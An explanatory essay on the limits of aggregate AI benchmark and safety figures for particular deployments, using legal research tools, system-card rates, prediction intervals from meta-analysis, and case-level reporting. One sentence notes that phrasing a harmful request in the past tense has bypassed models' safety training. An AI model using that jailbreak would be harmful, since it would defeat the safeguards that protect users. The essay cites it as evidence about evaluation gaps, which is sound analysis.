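# Publishing aggregate AI capability and safety claims that do not apply to individual deployments

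## What an aggregate claim about an AI system says and leaves out

Companies that build AI systems, and outside organisations that test them, publish most of their findings as aggregate claims, which condense many cases into a single figure or rating. Examples include a success rate on a set of test questions, the share of answers that contain a false statement, and a risk rating such as "High". Hospitals, law firms and software companies consult these claims when they decide whether to use a system, but the tests behind them rarely involved the hospital's patients or the software company's code. The same difficulty existed before AI, since a regional earthquake forecast or a genetic risk score also describes a group better than it describes any one house or person.

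The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical capability claim, that leading models score over 90% on MMLU. MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, made up of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The score gives a hospital little reason to expect that a chatbot built on one of these models will answer nine in ten of its doctors' questions correctly. An exam question is complete and comes with a list of answers, one of them right, whereas a doctor's question may rest on an unfinished record. The 90% also pools medicine with law and chemistry, and it describes the model alone, without the hospital's software or a clinician checking the output.

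One aggregate safety claim comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests, capabilities and risks that OpenAI published with it. OpenAI forecast that 0.07% of conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, or 0.7 per thousand, would contain sexual content that its policies disallow. A software firm that builds Sol into a coding assistant can't use this figure as its rate of violations per task, for two reasons. First, OpenAI counted turns, and a coding task may take twenty of them. If every turn carried the same independent risk, about 14 tasks per thousand would contain a violation. Second, the risk per turn will differ, because OpenAI estimated it from the conversations of ChatGPT users who let the company use their data, and programmers make different requests. The firm's true rate may be close to zero. A company that sells romantic companion chatbots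 could see a rate many times higher than OpenAI's.

### Deployments, scope and the four parties

A deployment is one particular use of a system, with its own tasks, users, tools, settings and human checks. The developer builds the model, the evaluator tests it from outside, the deployer puts it to a particular use, and the user relies on its output. One organisation can have several of these roles. OpenAI both develops Sol and deploys it in ChatGPT, so its 0.07% is almost a deployment rate, but only for ChatGPT.

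Every aggregate claim has a scope: the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period behind the figure. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes comparing any two studies on these five points before joining their conclusions. In OpenAI's forecast, the system is Sol and the cases are text conversations from consenting ChatGPT users. To set the conditions, OpenAI took old conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had Sol write a new last reply. The outcome is an automatic label of "disallowed", which OpenAI concedes may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and the period is the run-up to the July 2026 launch. A figure transfers when it also holds for cases outside its scope. The coding assistant differs from the forecast in its cases and conditions, and it will also differ in system after the firm's next software update.

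Reynolds also explains why this so often goes unnoticed. The phrase "legal tasks" describes both what a benchmark contains and what a law firm does, so the benchmark score seems as if it must apply to the firm's work. Nobody is well placed to check whether it does, because the developer sees the test, the deployer sees the work, and no one sees all the steps between them.

An accurate aggregate figure can mislead a deployer in three ways. Deployments may differ so much that the average fits few of them. A deployment may run under conditions that the test did not include. Even a rate that fits a deployment exactly does not identify which of its cases will go wrong.

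### Differences disappear in an average

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia. An evaluator who pooled equal numbers of questions about each country would publish a score of 45.5%. That average would be correct, but far too low for a deployer in the United States and far too high for one in Ethiopia.

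Inferring facts about individuals from facts about their groups is an error that social scientists call the ecological fallacy. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* dates the term to 1958, but the classic demonstration is from 1950. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to relate race to illiteracy. Across the nine census regions, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across individuals, the correlation was 0.203. For birthplace, the two correlations had opposite signs. Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people (about 9.9% against 3.1%), a correlation of 0.118, yet regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, a correlation of −0.619. Anyone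 who inferred individual literacy from the regional figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

Robinson's table for New England shows 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents aged ten and over. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black residents from none to 76,000. The census counted about 4,000, which nobody could have worked out from the totals.

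Robinson wrote about correlations, and a benchmark score is a plain average, but the two cases are close in structure. A published success rate corresponds to the total in a table, and the rates in particular deployments correspond to the cells. If ten hospitals contribute equally to a 90% average, all ten may have a rate of 90%, or nine may have 100% and the tenth zero. A reader needs to know the spread between deployments to distinguish these situations, and that requires results broken down by deployment. Reynolds says a report has to keep as much detail as later uses of it will need, because nobody can recover the detail from the mean.

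### Test conditions and working conditions

Even if every deployment that resembled the test had the same rate, a hospital that used the system differently could get a different one. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A deployer who gives a patient helpline a friendlier manner could make this change without suspecting that it affects accuracy. In another study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but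 people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark results. Bengio and colleagues give no rate for those responses, so their account shows that such failures occur but not how often.

Results also depend on who uses the system. According to another study in the same review, a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how well a person and the model perform together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effects of AI vary substantially with users' expertise and prior experience with AI, and recommends that researchers state when others should not extrapolate their findings. A trial with senior radiologists may therefore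 not predict results at a clinic staffed by trainees, even if both use the same model on the same scans.

The evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe includes more than differences in conditions. Some benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, because models find shortcuts in multiple-choice formats or were trained on the test questions. Better test design could fix this, but not the other limit they name, which is that testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For instance, just putting a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed models' safety training.

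Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, and the models studied are older than those now on sale. Newer models score higher, but their developers do not claim to have closed the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, updated in September) acknowledges that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Deployments can do better or worse than tests suggest. Capability benchmarks often overstate practical usefulness, as Bengio and colleagues find, but many safety tests overstate how often a system fails, because their makers choose hard cases on purpose. OpenAI built one set of safety tests for both system cards around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. A deployer who took those rates at face value would expect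 far too many failures.

### A rate does not pick out the case that will fail

The remaining difficulty is what philosophers call the reference class problem. One estimates the probability of a single event from the rate in a group of similar events, but any event belongs to many groups, and their rates differ. John Venn described the problem in 1866, Hans Reichenbach took it up in 1949, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises for every main interpretation of probability.

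*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a standard example. Alfred attended a rodeo where 99% of the attendees got in without paying. Among the former boy scouts there, 10% did not pay, and among the Canadians, 33% did not. Alfred was the only Canadian former boy scout present. All three percentages are correct, but the evidence gives no rule for choosing one as the probability that he did not pay.

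An AI deployment can be in Alfred's position. In this invented example, a hospital in Wales uses a model to summarise patient records, most of them in Welsh and over a hundred pages long. An evaluator has accurately measured the share of the model's summaries that contain a serious error, which is 2% for hospital records, 9% for documents in Welsh and 20% for documents over a hundred pages. Most of the hospital's records belong to all three classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but none of these classes lies inside another, and nobody has statistics for long hospital records in Welsh. The hospital's true error rate could even fall outside the range of 2% to 20%. It could be higher if length and language compound each other, or lower if the records follow a strict template that makes them unusually easy to summarise.

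The hospital can solve this problem by checking a sample of its own summaries. If it finds serious errors in 6% of them, it knows roughly how many bad summaries to expect in a month and can decide how many reviewers to hire. But the 6% figure hardly helps a doctor judge a single summary. Her patient's record might be a scan of handwritten notes about a rare disease. Summaries of handwritten notes have their own error rate, and so do summaries of records about rare diseases.

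*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that a different understanding of probability could not help her. Even if she reads a probability as a degree of belief instead of a physical tendency, she still has to decide which facts should determine that degree of belief.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions in bulk. Suppose two statistical models both fit the available data but give very different predictions for a large number of patients. Those patients form a reference class large enough to check, and their outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. Whoever runs the check can then correct the faulty model, so two equally well-supported models cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of the population. The argument needs many cases with known outcomes, so it can help a deployer who handles thousands of records but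 not a user with only one. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the problem remains for individual predictions.

### Too coarse, or simply wrong

The figures discussed so far have been correct, but some published figures are wrong and need a different remedy. Sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, based on how they had built them. As Reynolds recounts, Magesh and colleagues then tested such tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The advertised claim was false, and explaining its scope would not have made it true. The 17% figure is also an aggregate claim, so a law firm should not expect exactly that rate either.

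An aggregate score can also be measured incorrectly. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Such a correction makes the score accurate but no more informative about a given clinic. Similarly, adding ten thousand questions of the same kind would make the estimate of the average more precise, but individual deployments would still differ from that average as much as before.

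Some aggregate figures are accurate but easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' uses. This is a score against a marking scheme, though it looks like the percentage of questions answered correctly. OpenAI also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which an answer exceeds 2,000; without that adjustment, Sol scored 64.1. Careless wording can turn a sound score into a false claim, for example when a company presents results on multiple-choice science questions as proof of "reasoning". To catch such claims, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests that policymakers ask what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

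### What aggregates are good for

Averages are well suited to comparing models. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and Sol through the same kind of simulation so that many of the errors in its method would affect both and largely cancel. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and that disallowed responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so one of these changes could be due to chance. A comparison can hold in a particular deployment even if neither model's rate does. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A software firm therefore has reason to try Astra first, although Sol could have the lower rate on some kinds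 of work.

Repeating the same comparison over successive models shows a trend. Stanford HAI gives the example of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark that researchers long used to gauge the progress of their methods. METR's time horizon serves a similar purpose, tracking the length of tasks that models can complete.

For public policy, the total is often what matters. If a chatbot handled 100 million turns a day, a rise in the violation rate from 0.05% to 0.07% would mean 20,000 more violations daily, regardless of which users received them. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* says that epidemiologists have heard so many warnings about the ecological fallacy that they tend to trust findings about individuals over findings about groups by default. A regulator with the same habit might ask for the rate at each hospital, find it low everywhere,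 and overlook the total number of patients affected.

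## Working out which deployments a figure covers

Before deciding whether to release a figure, a developer or evaluator needs to know which deployments it describes. This takes four steps: writing down the figure's scope, comparing that scope with the intended use, checking that any other studies in the argument connect with the figure, and measuring how much the rate varies between deployments.

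The AI legal research tools mentioned earlier are a useful running example. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext promised that its assistant, CoCounsel, does not make up facts, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that Westlaw's tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose them to suit a conclusion.

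The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model that Magesh and colleagues ran for comparison, but the improvement was much smaller than the sellers claimed.

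### Write down the scope

Reynolds records a scope in five fields: object (the system), population (the cases), conditions, outcome and period. An entry is useful only if it is specific enough for someone else to check.

The entry for the system should name the exact version and everything attached to it. A model, the same model connected to a legal database, a finished product with a citation checker, and a setup in which a lawyer corrects the memo are different systems, and each can have its own error rate. Reynolds wants the entry for the cases to give the rule used to select them, because readers can't tell from a list of past cases whether a new one would have qualified.

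The test conditions include the prompts, settings, tools and scoring method, as well as whoever plays the user. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which language models played retail customers and AI agents served them. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

The outcome field should state exactly what counted as a success or failure, because the obvious reading can be wrong. Caban also cites a review of ten agent benchmarks, which found that an agent could pass 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks by doing nothing. A reader who saw that 38% success rate would wrongly assume that the agent had given some passengers what they asked for.

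The period field covers the dates of the test and the version of the system in use at the time. A product often keeps its name when its model or database changes, so the name alone does not identify the version.

### Compare it with the intended use

The next step is to fill in the same five fields for the intended use. The table shows these fields for the hallucination figures above and for an invented law firm in Chicago.

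| Field | Figure from Magesh and colleagues | The firm's intended use |
|---|---|---|
| System | Three commercial research tools | One of those tools, plus a lawyer who checks every answer |
| Cases | Over 200 questions written to find weaknesses | Questions about evictions, as clients raise them |
| Conditions | Researchers enter a prepared question | Lawyers rephrase questions and ask follow-ups |
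| Outcome | The answer contains a false statement, or wrongly claims that a source supports it | An error remains in the advice a client receives |
| Period | 2024 versions | The coming year, with the current version |

All five fields differ, so the firm can't take 17% or 33% as its own rate. It can't adjust those figures either, because easier questions and a lawyer's check would both lower the rate by an unknown amount, and two years of product updates could have changed it in either direction. The firm can still use the study to learn which errors to look for, such as a real source cited for something it does not support.

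A difference in one field does not always rule out a figure. Reynolds allows the comparison if separate evidence, which he calls a bridge, covers the difference. To bridge the lawyer's check, for example, the firm could score the same answers before and after a lawyer corrects them. Converting both outcomes to percentages would not be enough, because a ten-point gain in benchmark accuracy does not correspond to a fixed change in the share of clients who receive bad advice.

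A publisher can't make this comparison for every deployment, but it can make it for the uses it advertises. LexisNexis's slogan might have failed on the outcome field alone, because it promised hallucination-free linked citations, whereas a lawyer wants a correct answer. In a trial question that Magesh and colleagues did not count in their results, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and that answer would have been wrong even with a working link to *Casey*.

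The comparison also reduces the work needed after an update. If only the model changes, the developer can reuse the rule for choosing cases and the scoring method. The developer still needs new evidence on anything the change could have affected, which will usually include the error rate.

### Two sound studies may not make one sound argument

The legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model uses them to write the answer. The sellers were confident in the answers because the databases were authoritative. But nobody had published a test of whether good documents led to good answers.

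Magesh and colleagues describe several ways that step can fail. Search software mostly looks for similar wording, but whether a case is relevant also depends on its date and jurisdiction. Some questions have no settled answer in any document. The model can also misreport what it has retrieved. For example, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

Reynolds generalises the problem into what he calls the non-composition principle. Suppose that good evidence supports an inference *C*₁, from a benchmark score to the quality of drafts, and that separate good evidence supports *C*₂, from the quality of drafts to the quality of finished work. It does not follow that anyone has good evidence for the combined inference, from the benchmark score to finished work. With Warr for "is warranted", he writes:

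Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

He gives two invented counterexamples. In one, two studies cover different deployments, so their results can't be multiplied to get an overall error rate. One study finds that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant texts. The other finds that lawyers who follow a written procedure catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a tool that finds its own texts. Multiplying the 10% error rate by the 1% miss rate would wrongly imply that one memo in a thousand goes out with an error.

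But suppose that the tool's search misses a controlling case, one that decides the question, on 20% of requests. The benchmark could not detect this, because it supplied the texts. The lawyers would not notice either, because they are checking for fabricated citations. Both percentages would be accurate, yet 200 memos in a thousand would be defective. Comparing the five fields would have exposed the gap, since the outcome is a correct answer in one study and a fabricated citation in the other. Closing the gap requires measuring missing cases against a list prepared without the tool.

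In the other counterexample, the argument fails even though every field matches. One study finds that defective drafts become rarer as benchmark scores rise. A second study, covering the same systems and requests, finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts. That rate does not hold for the high-scoring systems alone, because their defects are mostly omissions of cases, which are hard to spot, while the low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which are easy to spot.

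In a hypothetical example, a weak system produces 300 defective memos per thousand and lawyers catch 294 of them, while a strong system produces 50 and lawyers catch 21. Lawyers catch 315 of the 350 overall, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that they will miss 30 defective memos from the weak system and 5 from the strong one. They actually miss 6 and 29, so more defective memos get through from the system with the better benchmark score.

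In symbols, let *B* be the benchmark result, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the finished memo. The correct calculation is

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The study of lawyers gives only P(*Z* | *D*), the chance of each final result for a given state of the draft, averaged over systems. Using it here is safe if the benchmark score carries no further information about the final result once the state of the draft is known. In the example it does carry some, because the score predicts which kind of defect the lawyers will face.

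One could object that this is still a mismatch between fields, and that "defective draft" was too coarse an outcome. Reynolds agrees and recommends that both studies report omitted cases and invented citations separately, so that anyone who compares their fields can see the difference. But it is hard to know in advance which distinctions will matter, and an evaluator needs to understand legal work to do so.

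Measurement errors can also build up even when each step in a chain is a good match. Caban gives the example of a test that loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulation of users and 25% in scoring, which leaves 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). He offers this as an unproven rule of thumb, and no one can yet measure validity precisely enough to do this calculation for a real benchmark.

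### Measure the spread between deployments

If a new deployment's fields match those of the deployments behind the figure, it is the same kind of deployment. Its rate may still be far from their average, and only results from several deployments can show how far.

A hypothetical developer has records from ten deployments of 10,000 tasks each. Their failure rates are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 3.4 and 8.0%. The pooled rate is 2.0%, or 2,000 failures in 100,000 tasks. If the developer treats the tasks as 100,000 independent draws with one common failure rate, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9% to 2.1%.

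Only one of the ten deployments has a rate inside that interval. Seven do better, and a single deployment produced 40% of all the failures. The interval is narrow only because the number of tasks is large, and it is of little use to an eleventh customer trying to predict their own rate.

The customer needs a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the rate of one new deployment. The method comes from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. A "random-effects" meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true effect and that these effects follow a common distribution. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple interval for the true effect in a new study:

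*m* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here *m* is the estimated mean effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and SE is the standard error of *m*. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of studies. A confidence interval for the mean depends on SE, which shrinks as studies accumulate. The prediction interval also depends on τ, which does not shrink, because it measures real differences between settings.

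For the developer, each deployment takes the place of a study. The calculation works better on the logarithms of the failure rates, because on the raw percentages it would give a range from −3.5% to 7.5%, and a failure rate can't be negative. It runs as follows:

1. The natural logarithms of the ten percentages have a mean *m* of 0.316, which converts back to 1.37%. This is lower than the pooled 2.0% because logarithms reduce the pull of the 8% deployment.
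2. The standard deviation of the ten logarithms is 0.836. A small part of that is chance variation within each deployment's 10,000 tasks, and removing it leaves τ at about 0.83.
3. The standard error is 0.836 ÷ √10, or about 0.26.
4. With ten deployments there are 8 degrees of freedom, for which *t* is 2.306. The half-width is therefore 2.306 × √(0.69 + 0.07), or about 2.01.
5. The interval on the logarithmic scale runs from −1.69 to 2.33, which converts back to 0.18% and 10.2%.

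The three ranges below all come from the same ten deployments.

| Question | 95% range |
|---|---|
| What is the average rate in these ten deployments? | 1.9% to 2.1% |
| What is the average rate over all deployments like these? | 0.4% to 3.6% |
| What will the rate be in one new deployment like these? | 0.2% to 10% |

The middle row treats the ten deployments, not the tasks, as the sample. A developer who publishes "2.0%, plus or minus 0.1" answers the question in the top row, but most customers are asking the one in the bottom row.

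The same model gives the chance that a new deployment will exceed a particular failure rate. For a customer who can tolerate a rate of up to 5%, that chance is about 9%, which may be easier to act on than a range from 0.2% to 10%. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend that medical researchers report a similar number next to the interval, the share of comparable studies in which they would expect a relevant benefit or harm.

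Research in medicine gives some evidence of how often an average misleads. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined 479 meta-analyses with statistically significant results and some variation between studies. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new settings, included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. One of these meta-analyses pooled seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average, the steroids reduced symptoms by 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96. But the prediction interval ran from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, and IntHout and colleagues estimated a 14.7% chance that steroids would have no benefit or do harm in a new setting.

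### What the interval assumes

A prediction interval holds only for a new deployment that resembles the sampled ones. Higgins and colleagues call this "exchangeability": before seeing any results, we have no reason to expect a higher or lower rate in one setting than in another. The settings don't have to be a random sample, but it has to be reasonable to judge them similar. Suppose the developer's two worst deployments were the only ones that processed scanned documents. A new customer with scanned documents should then expect a rate closer to 3.4% or 8% than to 1.37%, and the developer should report the two groups separately. Customers who agree to share their records may also differ from those who refuse.

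The formula also assumes that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, which can't be verified from ten points. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* traces the interval to this assumption and describes the use of *t* as an ad hoc allowance for uncertainty about τ. Higgins and colleagues point to a theorem that avoids the assumption, since it puts at least 95% of any distribution within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. For the ten deployments, that gives a range from 0.03% to 56%, which is too wide to be useful to a customer.

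With few deployments, a single one can change the result. If the developer had never signed the customer with the 8% rate, the other nine would have given a pooled rate of 1.3% and a prediction interval from 0.26% to 4.9%, well below that customer's rate. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, criticise the formula because its validity depends on a large number of studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when the intervals contain the right share of new results on average. The range of 0.2% to 10% is therefore best read as a rough guide. The raw list already shows its main finding, that deployments differ by a factor of ten or more.

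Small samples within each deployment cause the opposite problem: they exaggerate the spread between deployments. If every deployment had a true failure rate of 2% and the developer checked only 50 tasks in each, about 36% of deployments would have no observed failures and about 26% would have an observed rate of 4% or more. The calculation therefore removes chance variation before estimating τ. A developer with results from only one setting can't estimate τ, however many tasks it has run there, so it can publish the average but has no basis for a prediction interval.

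### General rankings and particular jobs

Many deployers don't need an exact rate and only want to know which model will do best. A general ranking could still help them if the order of the models stays the same across different kinds of work.

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested this on routine office work. In his benchmark, KAMI, models use tools over several steps to search files, extract text, analyse spreadsheet data and query databases. KAMI randomises the questions and data so that a model can't have memorised the answers. Roig ran 35 model configurations, most of them eight times, for a total of about 170,000 test conversations.

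Models often ranked differently on KAMI than on other benchmarks. Qwen3 4B, a small model, had beaten the older and much larger Qwen2.5 72B on seven of the eight benchmarks for which its developer reported both scores. On KAMI it scored 50.5% with its reasoning mode on, against 71.1% for the older model. Roig also compared KAMI with the company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. The two rankings agreed on the best and worst models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was second from last on the index and near the top on KAMI. For the 24 models in both of his tables, the rank correlation works out at about 0.56, where 1 would be the same order. Between KAMI and τ²-Bench Telecom, a popular test of tool use, the correlation over 18 models is about 0.06.

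KAMI's overall scores also don't show which model is better for a particular job. Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6% overall, and Qwen3 14B, without reasoning, scored 58.7%. On one of the database tasks, however, the Qwen model gave 30 correct answers out of 30 in all eight runs, while Maverick gave between 10 and 20. On three spreadsheet tasks, the Qwen model succeeded once in 720 attempts. The better choice depends on which of these jobs a company has, but a company choosing by overall score would always pick Maverick.

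Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which produced the benchmark and has an interest in showing that other benchmarks fall short. His tasks are synthetic, and nearly all the models he tested are open ones that newer releases have overtaken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found evidence on the other side in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to predict scores on 38 benchmarks. The number explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The predictions failed in places, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

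The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues included models from several generations, and almost any test will separate a 2023 model from a 2025 one. They also checked their predictions against the same scores they used to fit the model, which makes the fit look better than it is. Deployers mostly choose between more similar models. A general ranking can help them make a shortlist, but Roig's results give them little reason to trust it for the final choice.

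Safety rankings can fail in the same way. Reynolds cites a study in which researchers gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism and racism in people. The models' answers were moderately consistent when the researchers reworded the questions. But for both traits, the models that scored worse on the questionnaires tended to behave better in matched practical tasks.

### Three tests with the same average

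A publisher that reports only a mean can prevent others from running any of these checks. Reynolds demonstrates this with three invented tests of 100 questions. Each test scores a model from 0 to 1 on every question, before and after a change such as adding irrelevant text to the prompt.

In test A, no score changes. In test B, 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20. In test C, no score changes, but ten of the questions have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after. The average change is zero in all three tests, so a report that gave only the average would describe the model as robust each time, even though half of the answers in test B got worse and a tenth of those in test C were very bad throughout.

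A second statistic, the average size of the changes regardless of direction, is 0 for test A and 0.20 for test B. But it is also 0 for test C, because the failures there stay the same. Finding those ten questions requires the losses themselves, in particular the average loss among the worst cases.

Something like test B occurs in practice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks. Reynolds calculates that the median net change was 0.7 percentage points, while results on individual questions typically changed by nearly 7. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they amount to one dataset rather than 32 separate confirmations.

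He also used a simulation to check that an evaluator with full results could detect a case like test C. He built data with a true change of zero and a true loss of 0.80 in the worst tenth of questions, and his methods estimated 0.001 and 0.79. An evaluator working with real results should run each question several times, then use half of the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure them. Otherwise some questions will enter the worst tenth through bad luck, and the loss will look larger than it is. The simulation shows that the two quantities can be distinguished, but not how often real evaluations resemble test C.

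### Publishing results case by case

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, proposed publishing the result for every test case. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The 90% also depended on whose faces were in the test. Testing only light-skinned faces would have raised it without improving the system.

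They recommend that reports break results down by features that might affect performance, and explain how the results were combined. They also recommend that benchmark designers vary those features on purpose and label each case, and that evaluators release every recorded result for every case, along with the details of the cases, so that others can run their own analysis. A hospital could then calculate a rate for the cases most like its own. Case-level results can also affect how the hospital uses a system. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found, which is a reason to keep a radiologist involved.

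Labelling cases takes time and expertise, and anyone who divides the data finely enough will find differences due to chance. Some records are private, and Burnell and colleagues add that researchers may fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. Later models may also train on any test questions that are released. Roig describes an earlier check that shows this effect, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published afterwards. A benchmark that generates new questions for each run, as KAMI does, avoids much of this problem.

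Adoption has been patchy. Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They named one encouraging exception, the language-model benchmark HELM, whose makers had released results for every case. Roig's paper gives scores for each task and run for some of its models, which makes the comparison of Maverick and Qwen3 14B possible. But Caban cites a review that found gaps in the reporting of all ten agent benchmarks it covered. In July 2026, Reynolds was still asking developers to keep results for individual test items.

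His request is more modest than the 2023 proposal. A developer can withhold some information as long as someone can check the claim it wants others to rely on. It could give an independent auditor access or publish suitably detailed summaries. The developer with ten deployments could list the ten failure rates and the number of tasks behind each, without customer names, which would be enough for anyone to calculate the prediction interval.

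## Deciding whether to publish, restrict or withhold the figure

A developer who knows how far a rate varies between deployments still has to decide what to do with the average. The ten deployments in the previous section had a pooled failure rate of 2.0% and individual rates from 0.5% to 8%. With results like these, the developer has five choices:

1. Publish the figure: "2.0% of tasks fail".
2. Publish it with a breakdown, such as the ten separate rates, or one rate for scanned documents and another for the rest.
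3. Publish only a range or a trend: "0.5% to 8%, depending on the customer", or "a third lower than last year".
4. Give it to a limited audience, such as an auditor, a regulator or customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.
5. Withhold it.

The developer can also combine these options, for instance by publishing the average and giving the breakdown to an auditor. Sometimes the law requires the developer to publish.

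A breakdown is usually the most useful to customers, but it can reveal who the other customers are, and rates for small groups are noisy. A range discourages customers from taking 2.0% as their own rate, but it doesn't show whether most deployments are near 0.5% or 8%. A trend leaves out the level, so a failure rate that fell by a third may have gone from 30% to 20% or from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Arguments for publishing

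Outsiders can't oversee a developer without knowing how often its systems fail in total, and often only the developer can supply that count. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) extends this argument to the evidence behind a figure. She works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but wrote the piece in her own name. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose new capabilities soon after noticing them, so that others have time to prepare.

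A developer could give the totals to a regulator in confidence. This works where the regulator can demand them, but it is a weaker check where the developer chooses who sees them. In the United States, rules on independent audits are still taking shape, and evaluators such as METR get only as much access as company policies allow, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

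A second argument is that leaving out figures can hide bad results. Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four. Readers could not know, because a missing score looks the same whether the result was bad or nobody ran the test.

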